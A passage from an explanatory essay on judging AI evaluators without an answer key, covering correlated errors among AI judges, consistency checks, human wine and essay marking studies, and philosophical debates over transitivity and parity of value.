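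k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.2 votes. If further judges were equally correlated with the rest, no panel could ever be worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for nine independent judges of similar ability. The majority verdict was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two other sets of items, the best judge was more accurate than the panel.

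Kohli chose many items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence. But the panel also provided only about as much information as two independent judges when it judged pairs of answers from RewardBench.

In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 assessed free-speech cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students and three AI judges (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) then rated how comprehensive each step of its reasoning was, using the court's own reasoning as a guide. The AI judges agreed with one another more than the students did, scoring 0.41 against the students' 0.09 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Yet each AI judge's ratings correlated only 0.16 to 0.33 with the students' average.

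The contrast is weaker than it looks. The students gave nearly everything a high mark, which leaves little room for their agreement to exceed chance. Their ratings were within one point of each other 87% of the time. Such a narrow range also tends to weaken any correlation with the AI judges. When the same raters scored conciseness, the AI judges agreed no more than the students did (0.08 against 0.11). The study is therefore some evidence that AI judges share habits that people don't, but it can't establish that the students were right.

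Efforts to make judges agree may strengthen such habits. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying the scoring instructions increased agreement among AI judges but not their agreement with people.

### Correcting for shared mistakes

Kohli could measure the correlation between errors because the correct verdicts were available. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, estimate it from the votes alone. Let Jⱼ be 1 if judge j votes "yes" and 0 if it votes "no". For each possible correct verdict y, their model makes the probability of a set of votes proportional to

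exp(Σⱼ hⱼJⱼ + Σⱼ﹤ₖ WⱼₖJⱼJₖ)

where hⱼ reflects how inclined judge j is to vote "yes", and Wⱼₖ how strongly judges j and k tend to vote "yes" together. Both can depend on y.

An extreme example shows why the second part matters. Suppose every judge votes "yes" half the time, whatever the correct verdict. When the correct verdict is "yes", the judges tend to vote nearly all "yes" or nearly all "no". When it is "no", their votes are evenly split. Someone who treats the votes as independent learns nothing from them, however many judges there are. But with enough judges, someone who knows the pattern can find the correct verdict almost every time, by choosing "yes" when the judges mostly agree, even if they agree on "no", and "no" when they are split.

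Amazon Science's *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* gives the accuracy of the method with ten judges:

| Task | One vote each | Votes weighted by estimated accuracy | Shared mistakes taken into account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this passage relevant? | 80.4% | 82.0% | 91.2% |
| Is this text toxic? | 69.5% | 69.4% | 79.2% |
| Assessing a summary | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.6% |

The last column shows the best version of the method for each task, which may slightly overstate its performance, but the gains are still large. They don't contradict Kohli's finding that weighted voting recovers at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, because the weighting methods Kohli tested assume independent errors.

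The method still needs some outside information, because the votes would fit equally well if every unknown correct verdict were reversed, with "yes" becoming "no" and "no" becoming "yes". Someone has to assume, for example, that the judges are usually better than chance. This assumption is a form of the philosophers' condition of initial credibility.

A simpler correction gives less weight to agreement among judges whose errors are usually correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) describes how this can backfire. If the errors of two groups of judges are negatively correlated, agreement between the groups looks unusually diverse and receives a high weight. But the verdict they agree on may still be wrong if one group produces most of the false majorities.

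### What disagreement can prove

Disagreement between judges supports firmer conclusions than agreement does. Suppose two judges each pass or fail 100 essays and disagree about 30 of them. If each essay has a correct verdict, exactly one judge is wrong about each of those 30. Together they make at least 30 errors, so at least one judge is wrong about 15 or more essays. This holds whether or not their errors are correlated.

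*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) turns this reasoning into an alarm. The user sets a standard, such as being right more than half the time on each kind of verdict. A program checks every possible number of correct verdicts of each kind. If no combination would allow all the judges to meet the standard, at least one must be failing it.

However, the paper's example doesn't support its conclusion. Two graders compared 25 pairs of answers. One chose A 5 times, B 10 times and a tie 10 times, while the other chose A 4 times, B 18 times and a tie 3 times. The paper concludes that at least one grader must have been right less than half the time on some kind of verdict. But suppose the correct verdict was A for 4 pairs, B for 16 and a tie for 5. Then the first grader could have been right on 3 of the 4 As, 10 of the 16 Bs and all 5 ties, and the second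 on all the As and Bs and 3 of the 5 ties. Both would be right more than half the time on every kind of verdict. This is also consistent with how often the graders agreed on individual pairs. The counts therefore don't prove that either grader fell below half, although human votes suggest that both did.

The general method is still sound if the calculation is right. Like other consistency checks, though, it can't identify which judge is failing or detect a mistake that all the judges share. Corrada-Emmanuel adds that an alarm may mean the test has no valid answer key, in which case the judges aren't at fault.

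### How much a pass is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much a pass should raise confidence in a judge. Suppose that half of all judges are good, that good judges pass a certain check 95% of the time and that bad ones pass it 60% of the time. Then

P(good given a pass) = (0.95 × 0.5)/(0.95 × 0.5 + 0.60 × 0.5) ≈ 61%

P(good given a failure) = (0.05 × 0.5)/(0.05 × 0.5 + 0.40 × 0.5) ≈ 11%

A pass raises the probability that the judge is good from 50% to 61%, while a failure lowers it to 11%. This is because most bad judges also pass this check, and good judges rarely fail it.

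The value of a pass as evidence depends on the ratio between the pass rates of good and bad judges. If both pass 95% of the time, the probability that a judge is good stays at 50% after a pass. A pass can even count slightly against a judge. The imaginary judge that always picks the longer answer passes the swap test every time. If all bad judges were like that and good ones passed 95% of the time, a pass would lower the probability that a judge was good from 50% to 49%. Training judges on known checks also makes a pass weaker evidence, because it helps bad judges pass.

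Passing several different checks can provide much stronger evidence than passing one. With the original figures, each pass multiplies the odds that the judge is good by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.58. Five passes multiply them by about 10 and raise the probability from 50% to 91%, if the results are independent among good judges and among bad ones. If every judge that passes one check, good or bad, also passes the other four, the five passes provide no more evidence than the first. Five rewordings of the same question are probably closer to this case than five checks for different faults.

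The figures of 95% and 60% can't come from the checks. To estimate them, a tester needs judges already known to be good or bad, usually from their results on tasks with known answers. The tester also has to assume that the pass rates would be similar on tasks without known answers.

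## How have human experts been tested without an answer key?

A wine competition has no list of correct scores, but its organisers can test a judge's consistency by pouring the same wine more than once. Robert Hodgson, of the Fieldbrook Winery in California, had the organisers do this at the California State Fair. *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) describes how each panel of four expert judges tasted a series of 30 wines that included three samples from one bottle. Between 65 and 70 judges took part each year from 2005 to 2008.

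Only about 10% of the judges scored the identical samples within one medal category. Another 10% sometimes scored the same wine anywhere from bronze to gold. The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked.

As a rough comparison, a judge who picked at random between no medal, bronze, silver and gold would give three identical samples the same result 1/16 of the time, or about 6%, and would give one a bronze and another a gold about 28% of the time. The real judges gave both a bronze and a gold much less often than that, so they weren't guessing. But the share who passed was not far above what chance alone could produce.

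Later tests support that reading. Hodgson was still running them in 2013. Improbable Research's *Judging and whining about the judging of wine* (2013) quotes him telling *The Observer* that about 10% of judges were consistent, and that those who were consistent one year "were ordinary the next year". If consistency were a lasting skill, the same judges should be consistent from year to year.

*How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which 27 general practitioners read 45 case descriptions, five of them twice, and estimated each patient's probability of heart failure. The two estimates for a repeated case were within 10 percentage points of each other 62% of the time, and more than 20 points apart 13% of the time.

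### An index that divides discrimination by inconsistency

A wine judge who gave every glass a silver medal would pass Hodgson's test. In 2003 David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed a measure that also requires a judge to tell different items apart, which combines invariance and a form of sensitivity in one number. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index is

CWS = discrimination/inconsistency

Discrimination is how much a judge's scores vary between different items, and inconsistency is how much they vary when the judge scores the same item again. Suppose a judge scores n items r times each. Let xᵢⱼ be the score for item i on occasion j, mᵢ the judge's average for item i, and m the average of all the scores. Then

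discrimination = r × Σ(mᵢ − m)²/(n − 1)

inconsistency = Σ(xᵢⱼ − mᵢ)²/(n(r − 1))

Three hypothetical tasters each score three wines twice. Wine A is the best and wine C the worst, but wine B comes in the heaviest bottle and wine A in the lightest. The careful taster judges the wine itself. The indifferent taster gives every wine 85 both times, except for one slip. The bottle-weigher scores each wine by the weight of its bottle.

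| Taster | Wine A | Wine B | Wine C | Discrimination | Inconsistency | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90, 92 | 84, 86 | 78, 80 | 72 | 2 | 36 |
| Indifferent | 85, 85 | 85, 85 | 85, 86 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 1 |
| Bottle-weigher | 79, 79 | 91, 91 | 84, 86 | 72 | 0.67 | 108 |

The careful taster's averages are 91, 85 and 79, so discrimination is 2 × (6² + 0² + 6²)/2 = 72. Each of the six scores is one point from the average for its wine, so inconsistency is 6/3 = 2.

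The indifferent taster's index is 1, about what random scoring tends to produce, so the index correctly identifies this taster as a poor judge. Without the slip, the index would be 0/0, which is undefined, but zero discrimination is enough to disqualify the taster. The bottle-weigher, however, scores three times as high as the careful taster, because weight is easier to measure consistently than quality.

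Weiss and Shanteau regard a high index as necessary for expertise but not sufficient, and acknowledge that someone who consistently responds to an irrelevant feature can score highly. Their remedy is to choose the right behaviour to measure, which takes knowledge of the field. A tester could expose the bottle-weigher by pouring the same wine from a light bottle and a heavy one, but only if the tester had already thought that weight might matter.

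Like the reliability statistics that Zhu examined, the index depends on how much the items differ in quality. It can therefore compare judges who scored the same wines, but it can't provide a pass mark that applies to every set of wines.

### Does the index pick out real experts?

The best way to test the index is to use it on a task that has right answers and compare the results. Mellers and colleagues cite an experiment in which twelve experienced golfers putted towards a target from nine starting points at three distances. The index used only how far the ball travelled, not the target's location or distance. A player who hit the ball consistently further from the more distant points got a high score, even if every putt overshot.

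The golfers' ranking by this index had a correlation of 0.68 with their ranking by accuracy. That is encouraging, but with only 12 golfers, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. In a similar experiment, 20 students did mental arithmetic under time pressure, and the correlation was 0.46.

A simpler measure did better for the golfers. Ranking them by how close their putts came to the group's average distance gave a correlation of 0.89 with accuracy. They could all see the target, so their average was close to the correct distance. A group judging quality may share a mistaken idea of what counts as good, which would make its average less reliable.

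The index did less well with pilots. In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in weather scenarios. In the first of their two studies, the three groups' scores did not differ significantly and were unrelated to flying experience. Experience may not have made the pilots better judges of risk. It is also possible that anyone can consistently rate storms as riskier than light cloud, which is enough for a high score without knowing what an aircraft can survive.

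Mellers and colleagues studied superforecasters, who had already proved accurate by ranking in the top 2% of participants in a series of forecasting tournaments about world events. They asked superforecasters, less accurate forecasters and undergraduates what probability was conveyed by statements such as "It is likely that" a certain event will happen. A consistent person should assign "likely" a similar probability whatever the event, and a discriminating person should assign "almost certain" a much higher probability than "almost impossible". Other tasks tested whether people reasoned in line with the laws of probability.

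The superforecasters matched or beat the other groups on consistency, discrimination and coherence. But they were also more intelligent and more open-minded than the average forecaster, which could explain both their accuracy and their consistency. Their results also don't show that consistent people are generally accurate. Most of the earlier studies that Mellers and colleagues review found only weak links between coherence and accuracy. Coherence was more useful for combining forecasts. In some experiments, giving more weight to people who had done well on coherence tasks made a group's forecasts over 30% more accurate than a simple average.

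### Comparing children's writing

Schools face the wine competition's problem on a much larger scale, because teachers mark millions of essays with no correct mark to compare them with. One response is comparative judgement, in which judges see two pieces of writing and say only which is better. A statistical model then turns many of these verdicts into a scale, much as the Bradley-Terry method does for AI judges. Walland and Benton (2026), in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, trace the method to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who argued in 1927 that people are better at comparing things than at judging them one at a time.

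Comparison can make human verdicts more repeatable. Tes reported on a trial in which 30 teachers and a senior moderator assessed the writing of 349 children in their last year of primary school. A teacher and the moderator gave a piece the same grade 70% of the time using the official marking criteria and 88% of the time using comparative judgement. Some of this gain may come from collecting more opinions. Benton and Gallacher's *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* compared the two approaches on English exam essays and found that the number of judgements could explain any advantage of comparison over ordinary marking.

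The British company No More Marking sells comparative judgement to schools and now uses AI judges for most of it. The company first had a language model mark each piece of writing separately, but switched to comparisons because the model made what its *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* calls "baffling errors". The company recommends that AI judges make 90% of the comparisons and teachers make the other 10%.

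In April 2026, two of its leaders, Christodoulou and Wheadon, reported in *The black box of AI assessment* that the AI judges agreed with one another more often than human judges did. An AI judge and a human agreed on 82–83% of comparisons of creative writing, while two humans agreed on about 85%. Christodoulou and Wheadon take this as a sign that the AI judges value broadly the same things as people.

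To interpret those figures, suppose that one essay in each pair really is better, that every human judge has the same chance of picking it, and that all mistakes are independent. Two humans who agree 85% of the time must then each be right about 92% of the time, because 0.92² + 0.08² is about 0.85. An AI judge that agrees with them 82.5% of the time must be right about 89% of the time. Two such AI judges would agree with each other on only about 80% of pairs, compared with 85% for two humans.

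Since the AI judges agree with each other more often than humans do, the mistakes can't all be independent. Perhaps the AI judges share a preference that people lack, such as a liking for long words. Or perhaps people share a weakness, such as marking down untidy handwriting, that the AI judges don't have, in which case the AI judges could be more accurate. We can't tell which is true from agreement rates alone.

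### Evidence from outside the verdicts

Christodoulou and Wheadon therefore offer other evidence of validity. Children's writing usually improves quickly at first and then more slowly. When AI judges assessed writing from Australian pupils in Years 2 to 6, the average scores closely followed that pattern. A good measure should also give a child broadly similar results from one session to the next. In a natural experiment, some schools used AI judges and others used human ones, and the correlations between sessions were very similar in both groups.

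A judge that scored at random would be unlikely to produce both results. A judge that scored by word count could produce them more easily, since older children generally write more, and a child who writes a lot in one session will probably do so in the next. A harder test would compare children of the same age whose essays were the same length.

The company also examines cases where AI and human judges disagree. In one assessment, human judges gave 133,983 verdicts on about 70,000 pieces of writing from 177 secondary schools. The AI judges disagreed with 22,913 of them, or 17%. Half of these disagreements involved pieces no more than 15 points apart on a scale from about 300 to 700, and only 324 involved pieces more than 80 points apart.

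When Christodoulou reviewed the largest disagreements across the company's assessments, most involved a teacher who had pressed the wrong button or been misled by bad handwriting. Rereading the essays is a real check because it can show that one verdict was plainly wrong. But the size of a disagreement is a less neutral measure than it looks, because AI judges made most of the comparisons used to build the scale. If they all overrated an essay, its score would rise, and a teacher who disagreed would appear to have made a large error.

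A review of disagreements also cannot reveal mistakes that teachers and AI judges share. No More Marking has found errors on the AI side too, including some that arise before judging begins. It acknowledges that the software that transcribes handwriting sometimes improves a child's writing, which can lead to the wrong verdict.

All this evidence comes from a company with a commercial interest in the result. Christodoulou and Wheadon say they still want to compare the AI scores with separate tests of reading and mathematics, study how the judges handle unusual responses, and find out whether teaching changes once pupils know that an AI will assess them.

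### What other researchers found

The most detailed outside evidence concerns older students. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. Each model also marked 165 of the assignments five times each, with test-retest reliability between 0.968 and 0.999.

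These models would score very high on the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index. If r is the test-retest reliability, five repeats give an index of roughly (1 + 4r)/(1 − r), which is about 150 for the least repeatable model and 5,000 for the most. Yet their marks agreed only moderately with the human ones. The rank correlation was 0.58 to 0.67 at Cambridge, but 0.34 to 0.46 at Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan. In the earlier research that Corsi and colleagues cite, the correlation between two human markers was usually 0.47 to 0.93.

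All three models gave marks closer to the middle than the human markers did. When the human markers put two assignments 10 points apart, the models' marks differed by only 2.5 to 3 points on average. The average of the three models' marks was nearly 12 points too low for first-class work and nearly 12 points too high for work that people had marked below 50.

The three models erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. They agreed with one another most closely at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed least with the human markers. But some of these apparent errors may be errors in the human marks. The researchers had only one official mark for each assignment, so if that mark was too low, three accurate models would all appear to have marked too high.

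There is also some evidence of what the models were responding to. Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of each assignment, such as length, vocabulary and sentence structure. The human marks were reliably correlated with five of them and the models' combined marks with 20. But the combined marks are averages of three models, which removes random noise and makes correlations easier to detect, and at Nottingham the models' marks were no more closely tied to these features than the human marks. Still, the University of Cambridge concludes in its summary of the project that the AI marks were oversensitive to essay length and range of vocabulary.

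Two smaller studies also give reason for caution. TUM's *AI as Essay Grader* (2025) describes a comparison of language models with 37 teachers, who rated 20 German school essays on ten criteria. It presents AI as helpful with spelling but risky with content. In *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, researchers had two versions of ChatGPT mark 50 bioscience essays. William Kay, one of the researchers, said in Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* that universities should not rely on language models to grade extended work.

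None of these studies tested No More Marking's method. They had models mark work against a scale or criteria, which is closer to the approach the company abandoned, and two of the three used university work. They therefore cast doubt on AI marking in general but do not refute the company's results.

Results from school exams are more favourable. *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (2026) uses answers from GCSEs, which pupils in England take at about 16. Two examiners had marked each answer. In English, the best models agreed with the examiners considerably more than the examiners agreed with each other.

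A steady judge should agree with each examiner more closely than the examiners agree with each other. Suppose each examiner's mark is the true quality plus an independent error, and the two examiners' marks have a correlation of 0.64. A judge that measured quality perfectly would then have a correlation of √0.64, or 0.8, with each examiner. But a judge that had learned the examiners' shared prejudices could agree with them just as closely.

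The same reasoning shows when human marks are useless as a benchmark. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), the average rank correlation between human markers on physics essays was only 0.054. Even a perfect judge would have a correlation of about 0.23 with a single marker. Showing the AI judges example essays brought their average mark closer to the human average, but didn't help them rank the essays as people had.

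### Can later results stand in for an answer key?

One way to test judges without an answer key is to check whether their marks predict students' performance on other tasks that good writers should do well. Benton and Gallacher scored the same essays by different methods, then compared how well each set of scores predicted the students' results on separate assessments. Combining several markers' scores improved the predictions, and so did adjusting the scores statistically. Walland and Benton also compare marking methods by both predictive value and reliability.

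This kind of test can expose a consistent bias. If a judge rewards neat formatting, and formatting is unrelated to a student's other results, the judge's marks will predict those results poorly. The planned comparison of No More Marking's scores with reading and mathematics tests would work the same way.

But later results measure the student rather than the essay the judge is supposed to assess. A judge that rewards a wide vocabulary might predict exam results well, because students with wide vocabularies tend to do well in exams, and still undervalue a brilliant essay in plain words. The test also requires a later result to predict, such as a pupil's next exam, and a poem or a bottle of wine has none that would show how good it was.

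## Must a good judge of taste or value be consistent?

Suppose a judge ranks poem A above B, B above C, and C above A. This cycle proves that the judge has made a mistake only if correct verdicts can't form a cycle themselves. The laws of probability determine which consistency rules correct forecasts must follow, but for judgments of taste and value, each rule has to be justified separately.

The easiest rule to defend is that the same poem deserves the same verdict. Most philosophers, including many who deny that there are facts about value, accept supervenience, the principle that two things can't differ in value unless they also differ in some other way. The repeat and swap tests change nothing about a poem, so they remain hard checks even in matters of taste, as long as the judge may declare a tie. The rules about rankings, ties and rewording are more open to dispute.

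### A cycle from three sensible criteria

A judge who cares equally about originality, clarity and feeling gives three poems these marks out of ten:

| Poem | Originality | Clarity | Feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 | 6 |
| B | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 8 | 7 |

When comparing two poems, the judge prefers the one that is better on most criteria. A beats B on originality and feeling, B beats C on originality and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and feeling. These preferences form a cycle, even though the judge followed one sensible rule throughout.

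People sometimes choose this way. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, had 62 college students choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988), in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, give the details. Candidate A was very intelligent, plain and well off. B was intelligent, very good-looking and poor. C was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. Seventeen students, or 27%, chose in a cycle, and all 17 preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, as the majority rule predicts. Careless answers should produce cycles in both directions about equally often, so the chance of all 17 running the same way would be about 1 in 65,000.

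The other 45 students ranked the candidates without a cycle, 21 of them in order of intelligence. The experiment was informal, and May had designed the candidates so that the majority rule would produce a cycle. A more recent experiment, *Transitive Mate Preferences*, compared four models of partner choice that require transitivity with four that don't, and the transitive models explained people's choices better. People's preferences may therefore be transitive most of the time but still form a cycle when the options are as evenly balanced as May's.

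A critic can reply that the majority rule is a poor way to judge poems because it ignores the size of each difference. A beats B by one mark on two criteria and loses by four marks on the third. Adding up the marks gives B 22, A 20 and C 19, which ranks the poems without a cycle. But adding them assumes that a mark for clarity is worth as much as a mark for feeling, and a judge may have no good reason to believe that.

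Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe a harder case, with twelve equally important criteria and a judge who can only rank the works on each one. The judge can produce a cycle among twelve works even by following the demanding and very tempting rule that one work is better than another if it ranks higher on eleven of the twelve criteria. This happens if the ranking is 1, 2, 3, …, 12 on the first criterion, 2, 3, …, 12, 1 on the second, and so on. Each work then beats the next on eleven criteria, and the twelfth beats the first on eleven. Bar-Hillel and Margalit conclude that transitivity is a powerful requirement but not always an overriding one.

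A cycle can also arise because different pairs of items allow different comparisons. In another of their examples, three students compete for a scholarship. X has an A in English and a B in maths, Y has a B in English and an A in history, and Z has an A in maths and a B in history. A judge who gives most weight to the subject two students share will prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Each comparison relies on the most direct evidence available, but a judge who saw all three records together would probably call it a tie.

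Feng and colleagues similarly attribute AI judges' inconsistent rankings to the use of different criteria for different pairs. May's reasoning suggests a way to test this explanation. A cycle that comes from weighing criteria should run in the same direction each time the judge repeats the comparisons, whereas random errors should produce cycles in both directions. If each of three judges on a panel ranks the poems by a different criterion, their majority verdicts form a cycle even though no judge contradicts itself. A cycle in a panel's verdicts is therefore not evidence that any member made a mistake.

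### Could "better than" itself run in a circle?

In all these cases, a critic can blame the method of choosing and still believe that the options have a correct order. The philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin have argued, more radically, that "better than" itself may not be transitive.

Carlson's *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* quotes an example from Rachels (1998). Outcome A is a year of excruciating agony, B is 100 years of slightly less intense pain, and C is 10,000 years of pain slightly less intense than that. The duration grows a hundredfold at each step until Z, which is 10⁵⁰ years of mild pain. Each outcome seems worse than the one before, because the hundredfold increase in duration outweighs the slight drop in intensity, yet Z seems better than A.

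Temkin (2014), in *Rethinking the Good*, has asked thousands of people two questions. The first is whether it would be better to suffer a certain pain or a slightly milder one that lasts two, three or five times as long. The second is whether a very long life would be better with fifteen mosquito bites a month and two years of torture, or with sixteen bites a month and no torture. Temkin estimates that over 95% of people prefer the shorter pain in the first case and the extra mosquito bite in the second. But a chain of small steps, each to a slightly milder and longer pain, leads from the torture to the extra bite, and by the first answer each step is a change for the worse. If "better than" is transitive, it follows that the torture is better than the extra bite, which contradicts the second answer.

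Ordinary tests for cycles would detect such a chain if the judge picks a winner for every pair of outcomes from A to Z. A beats B but loses to Z, so the chain must contain two adjacent outcomes, say M and N, where A beats M but loses to N. Since M beats N, the three form a cycle. If the judgments in Temkin's examples are all correct, some cycles are correct too, and transitivity is not a hard check for verdicts about value.

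For years Temkin drew that conclusion, but now makes the weaker claim that three attractive principles can't all be true. The first is transitivity, the second is that a slightly milder pain is worse if it lasts much longer, and the third is that no amount of very mild pain is worse than a long period of torture. Temkin compares this to being a juggler who has to drop one of several valuable balls and can't bear to drop any.

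The dispute reflects two views of value. On what Temkin calls the Internal Aspects View, an outcome's value depends only on the outcome itself. Each outcome could then have its own score, and a ranking by score is always transitive. On the Essentially Comparative View, the considerations that matter can depend on which outcomes are being compared. Duration might decide between two neighbours in the chain, while intensity decides between the first outcome and the last. Similarly, a literary critic might compare two equally profound novels by their wit, but ignore wit when one novel is profound and the other trivial.

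John Broome, in *Weighing Lives* (2004), replies that transitivity is part of what comparatives mean. "Heavier than" is transitive because being heavier means having more weight, and being better likewise means being good to a greater degree. On this account, anyone who says that A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A has contradicted themselves, however natural each judgment seems.

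Some relations do run in a circle. Going the shorter way round the globe, Tokyo is east of London, New York is east of Tokyo, and London is east of New York. But cities don't have different amounts of eastness, so this isn't a comparison of degrees. People who hold the Essentially Comparative View can say that "better than" is not always a comparison of degrees either. Broome's argument doesn't refute them, since that is the point in dispute, but it shows that they must treat "better" very differently from "heavier", "hotter" or "longer".

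Another reply, *Defending transitivity against Zeno's paradox* (Voorhoeve and Binmore, 2005), compares the chain with the ancient puzzle in which Achilles never catches a tortoise because he must always first reach the place it has just left. A pain can become milder at every step without ever becoming mild. If agony has an intensity of 100 and mild pain an intensity of 10, and each step removes half the remaining difference, the intensities are 100, 55, 32.5, 21.25 and so on. The chain never reaches 10, so there is no contradiction.

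Carlson shows that a small change makes the argument valid, but leaves open whether its premises are true. If each step reduces the intensity by the same amount, say one point, the chain reaches mild pain after 90 steps. People can also distinguish only a limited number of intensities, which rules out an infinite series of ever smaller reductions.

In *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making* (2006), Voorhoeve and Binmore explain why people might make such judgments by mistake. When two options are similar in one respect, people tend to ignore that respect and decide by another. In an example about job applicants, x scores 2 for intelligence and 6 for experience, y scores 3 and 4, and z scores 4 and 2. An employer who thinks intelligence matters more, but ignores one-point differences, prefers x to y and y to z for their greater experience. But z scores two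 points higher than x for intelligence, so the employer prefers z to x.

The employer ignored each one-point difference but treated the two together as decisive. Voorhoeve and Binmore argue that a rational person who noticed this would revise at least one of the choices. That seems right for the job applicants, but it is less convincing as an answer to Temkin, who has examined the whole chain of pains and still finds every judgment hard to give up. Human intuitions about 10⁵⁰ years may be unreliable, but Temkin replies that similar chains are possible with many people living at the same time instead of one very long life.

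### What a cycle can cost

Another defence of transitivity doesn't depend on the meaning of "better". Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines a professor in 1955 with three possible contracts: A, a full professorship at $5,000; B, an associate professorship at $5,500; and C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers A to B and B to C because the extra prestige is worth a slightly lower salary, but prefers C to A because the difference in salary is large. Starting from A, the dean charges $20 for each swap to a contract the professor likes better, first to C, then to B, then back to A. The professor ends up with the original contract and $60 less.

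A professor who saw this coming could stop after the first swap. Gustafsson therefore describes a version in which foresight doesn't help. The professor holds A and knows that the dean will make up to three offers, ending as soon as the professor accepts one. The first is to pay a small fee and keep A, the second is to swap A for B, and the third is to swap A for C. Refusing all three would leave the professor with A for nothing. The professor reasons backwards:

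1. At the third offer, the professor would accept C, because C is preferable to A.
2. The second offer is therefore really a choice between B and C, and the professor would accept B.
3. The first offer is therefore really a choice between B and A with a small fee. If the fee is small enough, the professor prefers A and pays.

The professor has knowingly paid for something he could have had for free. Gustafsson concludes that cyclic preferences are irrational, even for people who will never face such an offer.

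This argument assumes that someone who prefers A to B would give up at least a little to have A instead. A judge of poems doesn't own them, so it gives up nothing. The people who act on its verdicts bear the cost, such as an editor who pays for new permissions every time an AI judge prefers a different poem for an anthology. The editor has a good practical reason to want a judge whose preferences don't form a cycle. But this argument is about what it is rational to prefer, while Temkin's is about what is better. If "better than" were cyclic, the editor could avoid the loss only by ignoring a true verdict.

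### Neither better, worse nor equal

Many of the transitivity violations in tests of AI judges involve ties, so it matters what a tie means. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Each surpasses the other in some respects, and it is plausible that neither was more creative overall. That doesn't make them equally creative, as a small improvement shows:

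1. Mozart was neither more nor less creative than Michelangelo.
2. A slightly improved Mozart would have been more creative than the actual one.
3. The improved Mozart would still not have been more creative than Michelangelo.

If the two had been exactly equal, any improvement to Mozart would have tipped the balance. They were therefore not equal either.

One objection is that one of the two artists really was more creative, or that they were equal, and we can't tell which. Chang answers with a choice between coffee and tea. Someone may find that neither tastes better to them, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the original tea but not better than the coffee. It is hard to see what fact about their own taste this person could be missing. The answer is weaker for artists, because nobody has the same authority over who is more creative as they have over their own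 taste. There Chang relies on cases such as a hiring committee that studies two philosophers' work exhaustively and concludes that neither has shown more talent. The committee has positive evidence for this verdict, and anyone who thinks it must be wrong needs to explain why careful people keep making the same mistake.

Philosophers have drawn different conclusions from such cases. Some say that the two artists can't be compared, and Broome has argued that the word "better" is too vague to settle the matter. Chang argues that they are comparable. She imagines a series of sculptors that runs from Michelangelo to the very bad Talentlessi, each slightly worse than the last in one respect. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so they are comparable. She holds that a slight change in one respect can't make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart must also be comparable with each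 sculptor back up the series, including Michelangelo. Chang says that Mozart and Michelangelo are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

The series resembles the puzzle about a heap of sand, in which removing one grain never seems to stop it from being a heap. Chang acknowledges the resemblance and argues that vagueness doesn't explain parity away. If the three steps of the small-improvement argument are true, the consequences for consistency checks follow from it alone, whether or not Chang is right that parity is a fourth relation.

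A good judge can fail a check that requires ties to be transitive. She can tie the improved Mozart with Michelangelo, and Michelangelo with the actual Mozart, but rank the improved Mozart above the actual one, and be right all three times. Xu and colleagues' hard measure would count these verdicts as a violation, even on a finer scale.

The requirement that scores match comparisons also fails. Michelangelo would need the same score as both versions of Mozart, but the two versions need different scores. A judge that gives each of the three a number must therefore misrepresent at least one of the comparisons.

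Other checks still apply even if some items are on a par. Parity gives no reason to accept a cycle of strict preferences, in which a judge ranks poem A above B, B above C, and C above A. It also gives no reason to accept a judge that chooses an item less often after the item improves, which Ajayi and colleagues tested for. A slightly improved item may win no more comparisons than before, but it shouldn't win fewer.

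Gustafsson argues that gaps of this kind also expose people to exploitation. Someone who has no preference between A and B, or between B and a slightly worse version of A, might swap A for B and then B for the worse A. Neither swap goes against a preference, but the person ends up with a worse version of what they had. An editor can avoid this by refusing to swap when the judge declares a tie. Gustafsson describes a longer series of offers meant to exploit even people who refuse such swaps, but that argument needs more assumptions than the one against cycles.

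### When rewording makes a different poem

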